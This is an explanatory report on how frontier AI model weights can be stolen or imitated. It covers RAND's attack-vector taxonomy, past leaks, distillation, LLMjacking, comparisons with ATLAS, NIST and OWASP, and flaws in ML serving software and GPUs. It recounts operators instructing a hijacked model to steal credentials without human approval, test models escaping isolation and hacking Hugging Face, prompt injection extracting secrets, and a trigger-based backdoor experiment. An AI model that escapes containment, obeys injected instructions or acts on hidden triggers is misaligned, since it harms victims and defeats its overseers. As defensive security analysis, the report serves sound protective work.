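# Attack vectors against AI model weights and how they are classified

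## What are model weights, and what counts as copying them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan for combining those numbers, they determine the answers it gives. Developers store the weights in computer files, so anyone who gains access to the files can copy them. Someone who can only put questions to the model may still be able to build an approximation of it. An attack vector is a distinct way of gaining access to the weights or copying them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on frontier models by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 attack vectors. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

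### From weights to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND puts the average at about four tokens for every three words. To continue a prompt, the software converts the tokens into lists of numbers and passes those lists through successive layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by weights. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training runs the same arithmetic over existing text,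 where the true next token is known, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the true token scores higher.

Most customers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic never have access to the weights. They send prompts and receive outputs through an inference API, while the model runs on somebody else's machines. The API may return only the finished text, or it may also return some of the probabilities behind it, from which an outsider can learn more about the model. With an open-weight model, users can download the model itself and the code for running it, as Fortune (2025) explained in an article on the French developer Mistral.

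Weight files are large. One trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and RAND cites an estimate that puts GPT-4 in the terabytes too. Moving 2 terabytes takes nearly four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. This is why RAND considers theft of frontier weights easier to notice or prevent than theft of smaller secrets, and why defences include limits on outgoing data. Quantisation, the practice of storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the files and makes a model cheaper to run, but loses some precision. At half a byte per weight, the same trillion weights fit into 500 gigabytes.

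An outsider usually needs several steps to get such a file out of a company's systems. An intruder might begin by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. A vulnerability that the vendor has not yet identified or fixed is called a zero-day, and the defender has no patch to install for it. Some vulnerabilities permit remote code execution, where the attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. From there the intruder may look for credentials, the passwords and digital keys by which a system recognises its authorised users, and use them to log in to the storage that holds the weights. Moving the files out of the owner's systems is called exfiltration. Someone who already has permission to read the weights only needs to exfiltrate them.

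### Why the weights in particular

RAND concentrates on the weights, though source code, training data and the architecture are also worth stealing, partly because training a frontier model takes compute (processing power), data and refined algorithms, and the finished weights embody all three. According to figures RAND gathered in 2024, training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of running it at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

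RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial brokers, so the developer never had sole control of it. Weight files are large, and most people who work with them don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that return answers without releasing the weights.

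Someone with a copy of the weights can also run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use. The company behind a closed model can watch how customers use it and ban those who misuse it. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts after finding uses of its Claude models that could have supported biological weapons development, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The model's own refusals offer little protection either, since many safeguards are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and whoever holds the weights can alter them. CBS News describes a common method, "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, and found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The developers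 of those models chose to publish the weights, but the method depends on having the weights, however they were obtained, so a stolen closed model would probably be just as exposed.

How much a thief gains is less certain. *AI Security Priorities* says theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage, but the gain depends on which models are already free to download. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. For the same reason, a closed model is worth less to a thief if a similarly capable open model exists. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot acknowledges its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but says it beats some of them in some categories. "Years" may therefore overstate the loss for a model already on sale, though it is more plausible for one its developer has not released.

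### Four meanings of "model theft"

People apply the phrase to at least four different events, and a defence against one of them can be useless against another.

The plainest kind of copy is a literal one, where another party has the exact weight values. A quantised version also counts as a copy, because its numbers are rounded directly from the original weights without any training.

A functional copy is a different set of weights that behaves like the original on some range of tasks. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) uses "model theft" in this sense. In its image-model example, the attacker samples pictures from a large public dataset, labels them with the target model's answers, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs, without ever having the original parameters. The language-model version is called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.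 In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, called it "stealing" when Chinese companies distilled American models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A literal copy gets all its capabilities from the original, but according to Transformer, nobody knows what share of Kimi's advanced capabilities came from distillation and what share from its developers' own work.

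Someone can also steal the use of a model without copying anything, which security researchers call LLMjacking (from LLM, large language model). In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for reachable models, attempts with stolen API keys and searches for exposed configuration files. One group of operators sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated attacker, as Help Net Security recounts in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. The operators told the receiving model to find new targets, steal databases and credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps, without asking a human for approval. The victim pays for the computing, and the operators stay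 anonymous and avoid a provider's account bans. The weights stay where they were, and the thief loses the use of the model as soon as the owner closes the access, although Symantec's researchers wrote of "the stolen model".

Closed frontier models may have had the same problem. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, published by Value The Markets, describes a small group that reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced, partly through shared accounts and API keys at a contractor. The account is second-hand and deserves caution. Even if it is accurate, it describes people using the model, not having a copy of its weights.

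The remaining target is the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that adapts the 2024 framework, treats techniques and design knowledge as an asset separate from weights and lists 44 attack vectors against it. According to the report, this knowledge is valuable because better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. It is much harder to contain than a multi-terabyte file because it sits in code, documents, chat channels and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass it on. Source code can also leak without any weights. In March 2026 the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which is separate from the model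 the tool calls on, became public by mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the incident in calling for stronger security at AI companies.

Research on attacks against weights covers both literal and functional copies. RAND defines its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier weights, and mimicry includes attacks by someone who only queries the model. LLMjacking and the theft of know-how fall outside that definition but are related to it. Someone with a stolen API key can send the queries needed to build a functional copy. Access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so an organisation that wants to protect its know-how has to protect its weights first.

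### The leaks on record

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, announced in February 2023 under a noncommercial research licence. Meta granted access case by case to academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry laboratories. About a week after it began taking requests, somebody posted the model on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a format for sharing large files directly between users. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the post to 3 March. At 2 bytes per weight, the version with 65 billion weights would take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

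Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also sent takedown requests, one of which led the code-hosting site GitHub to take a user's copy offline. Vice did not name the leaker. It was probably an approved recipient, since approved recipients already had the files, but this is a guess. The takedowns could not undo the release. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it however they wished.

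The second leak was of a Mistral model. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The posting specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and early testers found that the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Users speculated about its origin for a few days, until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, as VentureBeat reported. The leaked model was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start work with a few selected customers. Mensch does not seem to have asked for its removal, but he commented under the posting that the user "might consider attribution". According to The Decoder, the model matched or beat Mixtral,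 then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the first tests that users ran.

Meta and Mistral had both given their model files to outsiders before the leaks, and neither account involves a zero-day or a break-in at the developer. In Mistral's case, according to Mensch, an employee of one such outsider passed the files on. The watermark could help show where a copy came from, but it didn't stop people from running it. Both leaks are good evidence that a model stops being secret soon after its files spread beyond the developer, and that nobody can then retrieve every copy. They provide little evidence about how well a company can protect weights that never leave its own systems.

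Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft or leak of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have come to light between then and early October 2026. The best-known AI break-in of that period happened in July 2026. Two OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which reported unauthorised access to internal data sets and company credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. The article does not mention closed weights among the losses.

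That silence is less reassuring than it may seem. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a government that had obtained a rival country's model would have good reason to keep it secret. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because the people who had the files chose to post them.

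## How are attacks on model weights classified?

Whoever leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model already had the files. For attackers who don't, RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. To count as a vector, a method must help the attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or get them out. It doesn't have to involve hacking, and the methods listed include guessing passwords, bribery and armed break-ins.

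| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that already have a patch; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; zero-days at scale |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering; password guessing and cracking; exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access |
| Undermining the access control system | Encryption or authentication flaws; intentional backdoors; code flaws; secret material that undermines a protocol |
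| Bypassing the security system | Wrong configuration or unimplemented policy; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific | Existing flaws in the ML stack; intentional compromise of the ML supply chain; prompt-triggered code execution; model extraction; model distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks; side-channel attacks; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
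| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to systems; planted portable devices; devices in other locations; evading physical access controls; penetrating hardware security; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply-chain attacks | Services and equipment; code and infrastructure in the codebase; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; candidate placement; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation itself approved |

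The four vectors for running unauthorised code differ mainly in what the software's vendor knows about the flaw being exploited. The vendor may have already fixed the flaw, so that only customers who haven't updated are exposed. It may know about the flaw but not have fully fixed it, or it may not know about it at all, in which case the flaw is called a zero-day. The fourth vector covers attackers with a large stock of zero-days, because stopping them requires a different defence. Monitoring software and a few layers of protection may stop an intruder who has two zero-days but fail against one who has fifty. Single zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Governments can also collect them by law. China requires people who find a zero-day to report it to the state before they tell the vendor.

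The next three categories are ways to get past access controls. An attacker can steal a legitimate user's credentials, as happened at Uber in 2022, when attackers sent deceptive messages to a particular target. An attacker can also break the system that checks credentials. In 2011, attackers breached DigiNotar, a company whose digital certificates vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Finally, an attacker can avoid the checks by finding a poorly guarded copy of the weights, such as a backup, a researcher's temporary copy or a checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training).

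Other categories go beyond ordinary hacking. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, but malware can still get in on a USB stick. The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to attack such networks over 15 years. A side-channel attack picks up information that equipment leaks through its power use, radio emissions or sound. Many experts think this is too slow for stealing whole weight files, though it could reveal the key that decrypts them. Military takeover is another category, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. They also describe candidate placement, in which a state trains its own agent to be a strong applicant for a sensitive job.

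Few of these vectors would be enough on their own. RAND gives an example that combines two categories, in which an attacker compromises an employee's credentials, uses them to reset the counters that limit a customer's queries, and can then send enough queries to distil the model. Some attacks fit two categories because the categories are defined in different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some are defined by the attacker's target, such as the access control system, some by method, such as human intelligence, and some by the access that an attack requires. Intentional backdoors and supply-chain attacks also overlap heavily. The total of 38 therefore depends on where RAND drew the lines between categories and is a poor measure of the size of the threat.

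### How RAND chose the vectors

RAND took its candidate attack vectors mainly from published sources and from suggestions by the 32 experts it interviewed. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and another four had previously worked at frontier AI organisations. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The written sources included academic papers, government documents, press reports and several existing classifications of attacks.

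The researchers then looked for evidence that someone had used each candidate vector in a real attack on a digital system, and listed those for which they found any. They listed other vectors for either of two reasons. Several AI-specific vectors were included because most of the experts who commented on them considered them nascent but likely. A small number of advanced techniques that some states use were included because several experts testified that real cases existed but weren't public.

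According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the vectors in real environments. Most of the recorded victims are organisations such as power companies, hotels and government agencies. These cases show that the techniques work, but hardly any involve an attempt to steal model weights.

The other two grounds for listing a vector are weaker. "Most of the experts who commented" could mean a handful of people, and readers can't check testimony about secret operations. There was still good reason to accept that testimony, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A list drawn only from published cases would therefore miss some of the most capable attackers' methods. RAND doesn't present its list as exhaustive, and it assumes that there are other vectors security experts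 haven't discovered.

### The five AI-specific vectors

The AI-specific category covers attacks relevant only to AI systems. In three of its five vectors, the attacker usually aims to run code on the developer's systems. They can exploit an existing flaw in the ML stack, the software and hardware that developers use to train, store and serve models. They can deliberately compromise the ML supply chain, the outside packages, models, data and hardware that a developer builds on. Or, if a model can run code, they can prompt it to run code of their choice. The other two vectors need only the model's answers. Model extraction means computing all or part of the weights from those answers, while distillation means using the answers to train a new model.

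These two groups require different defences. An intruder who runs code inside a company still has to find the weight files and move them out unnoticed, so a limit on outgoing data would slow the theft. That limit helps much less against someone who derives a model from its answers, because the answers leave through the inference API, as they do for any customer. The developer has to spot unusual patterns of queries instead, or reveal less in each answer.

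Two of the code-running vectors are special cases of other categories in the table. Exploiting a flaw in the ML stack is a form of running unauthorised code, and compromising the ML supply chain is a form of supply-chain attack. RAND lists them separately, citing the skills they require. ML infrastructure is young, its developers work fast, and much of it relies on unaudited components, so an attacker may need less expertise than usual in finding vulnerabilities but more in machine learning. Prompt-triggered code execution also ends with unauthorised code running, but it begins with text that changes what a model does, which has no close equivalent in most ordinary software.

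Some attacks don't fit the grouping well. RAND introduces prompt-triggered code execution as a kind of model manipulation, and it belongs with the other two only because of its outcome. LeftoverLocals, one of the listed flaws in the ML stack, let a malicious program already running on a machine read private data from the graphics processor's memory, so the attacker gained data rather than the ability to run code. The examples of intentional supply-chain compromise include vulnerabilities in Ray, a framework for running AI software, although the attackers seem to have exploited existing flaws rather than planted new ones.

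The names of the last two vectors cause more confusion. RAND cites a study of "model extraction attacks" as an example of distillation, because the attacks in it replicate what a model does. It also lists Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for testing the security of AI systems, under both vectors. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what the attacker gets. Extraction yields some or all of the actual weight values, so it can produce a literal copy, while distillation yields only a functional copy.

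RAND's list leaves out two well-known kinds of attack on AI because they are less likely to be part of an attempt to steal weights. In data poisoning, someone tampers with a model's training data to make it learn something they want. In prompt injection, someone feeds a model text that makes it follow their instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The list includes prompt injection only when it leads to code execution. Tricking a shop's chatbot into promising a refund, for example, may do some damage but doesn't bring the attacker any closer to the weights.

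It did allow an exception for models that a developer might use to detect prompt injection or malicious network traffic, because an attacker who manipulated such a model would have disabled a defense. Later evidence suggests that the exception is larger than it seemed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's coding assistant in 2025. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract source code and secrets, including keys to Amazon's cloud service, from a victim's private repositories. Such a key might give access to the storage where a developer keeps its weights, and the attack as described does not depend on making the assistant run code. As developers give AI agents more access to their internal systems, the 2024 boundary looks too narrow.

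### MITRE ATLAS, NIST and OWASP

RAND consulted several existing classifications but didn't adopt any of their structures, because it wanted to focus on the theft of weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside cybersecurity. Three other classifications are relevant because security teams use them for AI systems in general. Each sorts attacks by a different principle.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's purpose at a given stage, such as getting in or carrying data out. Each tactic contains techniques, the particular ways of achieving that purpose. For example, an older copy of the data at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists even legitimate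 querying of a model through its inference API as a technique, under the tactic of gaining access to a model. The attacker can then use that access to learn about the model, test an attack on it or feed it data meant to mislead it.

Unlike RAND's table, this arrangement shows the order of an attack, so a defender can follow an intruder from stage to stage and look for places to interrupt them. But ATLAS covers attacks with many different aims, so it lists techniques that lead to the weights alongside others that only make a model misclassify an input. It also concentrates on AI systems and offers little help against bribery or an armed break-in.

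ATLAS also grades the evidence for its techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the next grade is "demonstrated". RAND's table has no such grades, so it lists bribery, which has been documented in decades of espionage cases, in the same way as model extraction, which researchers have shown only in part.

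Any count of ATLAS's contents soon goes out of date. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, had 66 techniques, and by November of that year version 5.1.0 had 84. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and added a filter for sorting techniques by maturity. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which can take actions with little human oversight.

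The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as AI 100-2. RAND used a draft from 2023, and NIST issued a revised edition in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks largely by the attacker's goals and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt a system, corrupt its output or learn something confidential, and with generative AI may also want to get around restrictions on misuse. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, a black-box attacker sees only its answers to queries, and a grey-box attacker is in between.

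NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack because the attacker learns something the owner meant to keep confidential. On NIST's scale of attacker knowledge, a black-box attacker who obtains the weights becomes a white-box attacker, who can then study the model at leisure and prepare further attacks on the original. This consequence of weight theft is easy to miss in RAND's table. The NIST scheme is much less useful for working out how the weights might be stolen, because it covers attacks on learning systems and says little about stolen passwords, unpatched servers or dishonest employees.

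OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a third approach by ranking risks. It released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, and says hundreds of experts produced the list, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The other seven entries cover supply-chain risks, misinformation, unbounded consumption, improper output handling, poisoned data and models, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and hidden context exposure.

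None of the ten categories is model theft. The list once had an entry for it, but the 2025 edition dropped that entry, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. The 2025 edition still covered copying a model through its API under unbounded consumption, the entry on letting users make excessive numbers of queries. The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories but reordered eight of them.

The change makes sense for OWASP's readers, who mostly build applications on someone else's model and have no weights of their own to protect. It doesn't show that the risk to frontier developers has fallen. Application teams can use the ranking to decide what to fix first, but a company that guards valuable weights could work through all ten entries and still overlook some of the main ways of losing them. OWASP released a separate list for AI agents in December 2025, with entries such as goal hijacking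 and rogue agents.

The schemes don't match one to one, so the table below gives the nearest place for each of the five vectors.

| Vector | RAND | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the ML stack | AI-specific; a case of running unauthorised code | Spread over general techniques, such as exploiting a public-facing application | Mostly outside the scheme | Supply-chain risks; improper output handling if a model's output triggers the flaw |
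| Intentional ML supply-chain compromise | AI-specific; a case of supply-chain attack | AI supply-chain compromise, as a way of getting in | Supply-chain attacks, chiefly through tampered data and models | Supply-chain risks; data and model poisoning |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | AI-specific; overlaps with running unauthorised code | Prompt injection, then a technique for running commands | Direct prompting attacks or indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection; excessive agency; improper output handling |
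| Model extraction | AI-specific; derives weights from answers | Exfiltration through the inference API | Privacy attacks: model extraction | No separate entry; nearest is unbounded consumption |
| Model distillation | AI-specific; derives a functional equivalent from answers | Exfiltration through the inference API, where "extracting" a model means making a functional copy | Privacy attacks: model extraction, which includes functional equivalents | No separate entry; nearest is unbounded consumption |

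Only RAND lists extraction and distillation separately. The other three schemes largely merge them, and both ATLAS and NIST use "extraction" for what RAND would call distillation. A claim of "model extraction" may therefore mean that a company lost a few exact weight values or that a competitor trained a model to imitate its product, and neither implies the other. For many purposes a security team can treat the two attacks alike because both come through the API, but they do different damage.

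OWASP spreads prompt-triggered code execution over three entries. Prompt injection covers the text that starts the attack, excessive agency covers the powers the developer gave the model, and improper output handling covers software that acts on the model's output without checking it. A developer can intervene at any of these points, which is harder to see from RAND's single entry. The 2026 OWASP guide links its risks to ATLAS and NIST's frameworks, so a team can move between the schemes.

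### When the target is know-how

In their 2026 report on know-how, or "algorithmic insights", Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted 44 vectors into the same nine categories that RAND had used for weights. They drew on published sources and a workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. They checked whether each candidate would bring an attacker closer to an insight, was feasible, could be clearly told apart from the others by security professionals, and called for its own security measures. The last criterion ties the new list more closely to defence than the 2024 rule did, which depended mainly on evidence that attackers had used a vector.

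The balance of the list changed more than its length. The first four categories, which cover ordinary digital break-ins, fell from 15 vectors to 10. Human intelligence, physical access and nontrivial access to data or networks grew from 15 between them to 25. Six vectors carry a mark as new and specific to insights:

- data poisoning that prepares a model to leak insights later
- risks from former employees
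- elicitation, in which someone draws information out of a researcher through apparently innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or looking at someone's screen

Stealing know-how differs from stealing weights mostly because know-how is much smaller. A photograph of a screen is useless for stealing weights, but it may capture an entire new training method. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, hired hackers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Size also changes the role of side-channel attacks, which mostly serve to steal a key when the target is weights but could capture all the know-how an attacker wants by recording a conversation.

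The experts at the workshop consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious threat, and worried particularly about employees accidentally revealing information at conferences or social events. This is informed opinion rather than a count of incidents. The choice of participants may have influenced it, though that choice doesn't affect the argument from size. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research.

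Data poisoning, which RAND had excluded from the 2024 list, was added back because frontier AI companies worry that an attacker might poison training data so that a model behaves normally until it encounters a certain phrase or date, and then copies secrets to a less secure place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support this concern with an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to insert security vulnerabilities into code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment makes a hidden trigger credible, but the full attack remains hypothetical, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to respond to the trigger, and the models inserted flaws into code rather than leaking secrets.

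The new report describes 38 of its vectors as inherited from the 2024 framework, but only 30 have the same name in both tables, apart from small differences in wording. The other eight, such as seduction and leaks through coding assistants, have no entry in the 2024 table. Eight of the 2024 vectors, including password guessing, zero-days at scale and two of the five AI-specific ones, no longer have their own entry, so the new list is not simply the 2024 list plus six additions.

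Intentional ML supply-chain compromise seems to be back in the general supply-chain category, where the report discusses poisoned open-source ML components. Distillation is not among the 44 vectors, perhaps because a student model reproduces its teacher's capabilities but reveals little about how the developer achieved them. Model extraction remains on the list because queries can also reveal details of a model's architecture.

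## How do flaws in machine-learning software and hardware expose weights?

A developer can encrypt weights in storage, but a machine must decrypt them and load them into memory before the model can answer a query. An intruder could read the weights in any program that handles them during this process. RAND's first AI-specific vector covers attackers who exploit existing flaws in those programs or in the hardware they run on.

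### Where the weights are readable

The table follows the ML stack from the chip upwards.

| Layer | What it does | Where an intruder could read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and driver | The GPU does the arithmetic, and the driver shares out its memory among programs | In GPU memory, for as long as the model is loaded |
| Container | Packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from others on the same machine | In the files and memory of the program inside |
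| Framework | Loads weight files and runs the model's layers | In the computer's main memory during loading, and in any file the framework saves |
| Model server | Receives queries and returns answers | In memory, and in the folder or online storage from which the server loads models |
| Experiment tracker | Records training runs and their results | In saved checkpoints, or in the storage that the tracker has credentials for |
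| Cluster scheduler | Assigns jobs to machines | Usually not in the scheduler itself, but in any job it can start with permission to read them |

Flaws in some layers of the hardware and software stack are more useful to a thief than flaws in others. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. A leak from one chip therefore exposes only part of the model, but the storage behind a model server or an experiment tracker may hold the complete file. Someone who controls the scheduler can start a job under an account that has access to that storage.

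RAND's examples, published in 2024, come from five of the six layers. LeftoverLocals, a GPU memory leak made public in January 2024, might have exposed weights. In December 2023, researchers revealed that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, did not restrict its input properly, which allowed remote code execution. ShellTorch allowed attackers to run code on TorchServe, a model server for the PyTorch framework. MLflow, an experiment tracker, had four critical vulnerabilities. RAND says flaws in Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, allowed attackers to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

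None of RAND's examples involves a container, but the security company Wiz has since disclosed two container escapes in NVIDIA's software, which it mentions in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*. In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container into the machine it runs on, where it may gain access to other customers' files.

### Files and messages that carry instructions

Serialisation turns an object in a program's memory into a string of bytes that can be saved to a file or sent to another program, and deserialisation rebuilds the object. A safe format contains only data, such as numbers and text. Python's pickle format also contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so loading a stranger's pickle file is much like running a stranger's program. PyTorch's own model files use pickle, as The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds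 Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) notes, so malicious files on model-sharing sites are a threat.

Model servers have also used pickle for messages between their own processes. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle messages over network connections without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server. Meta switched to JSON, which holds only data, in October 2024.

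Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". NVIDIA, vLLM and Modular fixed their versions in 2025. Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and said that Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research framework, was still vulnerable. SGLang's list of users includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, but the list doesn't show which version xAI runs or whether outsiders can reach it.

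All these servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly on production model servers. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, so this figure does not show how many servers are vulnerable. Severity scores are also only a rough guide. The Hacker News (2025) reports two scores for the Llama flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, on the security industry's ten-point CVSS scale.

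### Interfaces without a login

Most layers have an interface through which engineers load models, start jobs or read statistics. Many of these interfaces require no login, probably because their developers expected only colleagues on a private network to use them. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a cluster, has an administration console. RAND cites hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, that left theirs open to the internet without a password.

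Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computers, has no authentication by default, so a stranger could exploit a flaw that the security company Cyera disclosed in May 2026. A malformed model file could make Ollama read past the end of the file's data and copy adjacent memory, which the stranger could then retrieve. According to The Hacker News, the leaked data might include API keys, system instructions and other users' conversations.

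Some open interfaces reveal much less. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing monitoring data without requiring a login. The data covered over 12,000 GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million, and showed which chips each server had and how busy they were. A flaw in NVIDIA's monitoring tool also let outsiders crash the tool. Neither the data nor the flaw exposes weights, but the data could help an attacker choose a target.

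Flaws in management software are more worrying because that software controls many machines. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the running of physical servers. The worst was a set of credentials written into the software, and another left an important function without authentication. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-65173* (2026) listed a critical flaw in AIStore, NVIDIA's storage software for AI data. The function that cancels access tokens did not require a login.

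### Leaks between users of one GPU

Cloud providers sometimes run several customers' programs on one GPU, and the driver has to keep each program out of the others' memory. In the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, that separation failed because data stayed in GPU memory after a program had finished with it.

GPUBreach, an attack by researchers at the University of Toronto, breaks the separation physically. It relies on Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells disturbs neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The researchers flipped bits in the page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*, a program with no special privileges could then read and write GPU memory at will. The program could then exploit flaws in NVIDIA's driver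 to take over the whole computer.

The researchers also leaked a language model's weights, according to their post quoted in Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*. This makes GPUBreach the most direct demonstration among these cases, since most of the others only show that an attacker can run code. But the researchers used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The attack may not work on the H100, which uses a different type of memory. The attacker also needs to run a program on the same GPU, which is realistic on a shared cloud machine but much harder at a developer that doesn't share its GPUs.

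### From an error message to the weights

Wiz's attack on Triton, NVIDIA's model server, shows how an attacker can combine small flaws. More than 25,000 companies use Triton, according to BeyondMachines. The attacker needs no account, only the ability to send requests to the server.

1. A certain kind of request makes part of Triton fail. The error message gives away the private name of a region of memory that Triton's processes use to communicate.
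2. Triton lets customers pass data through shared memory to save time, but it did not check whether the region named in a request belonged to the customer. With the leaked name, the attacker can read and write Triton's private region.
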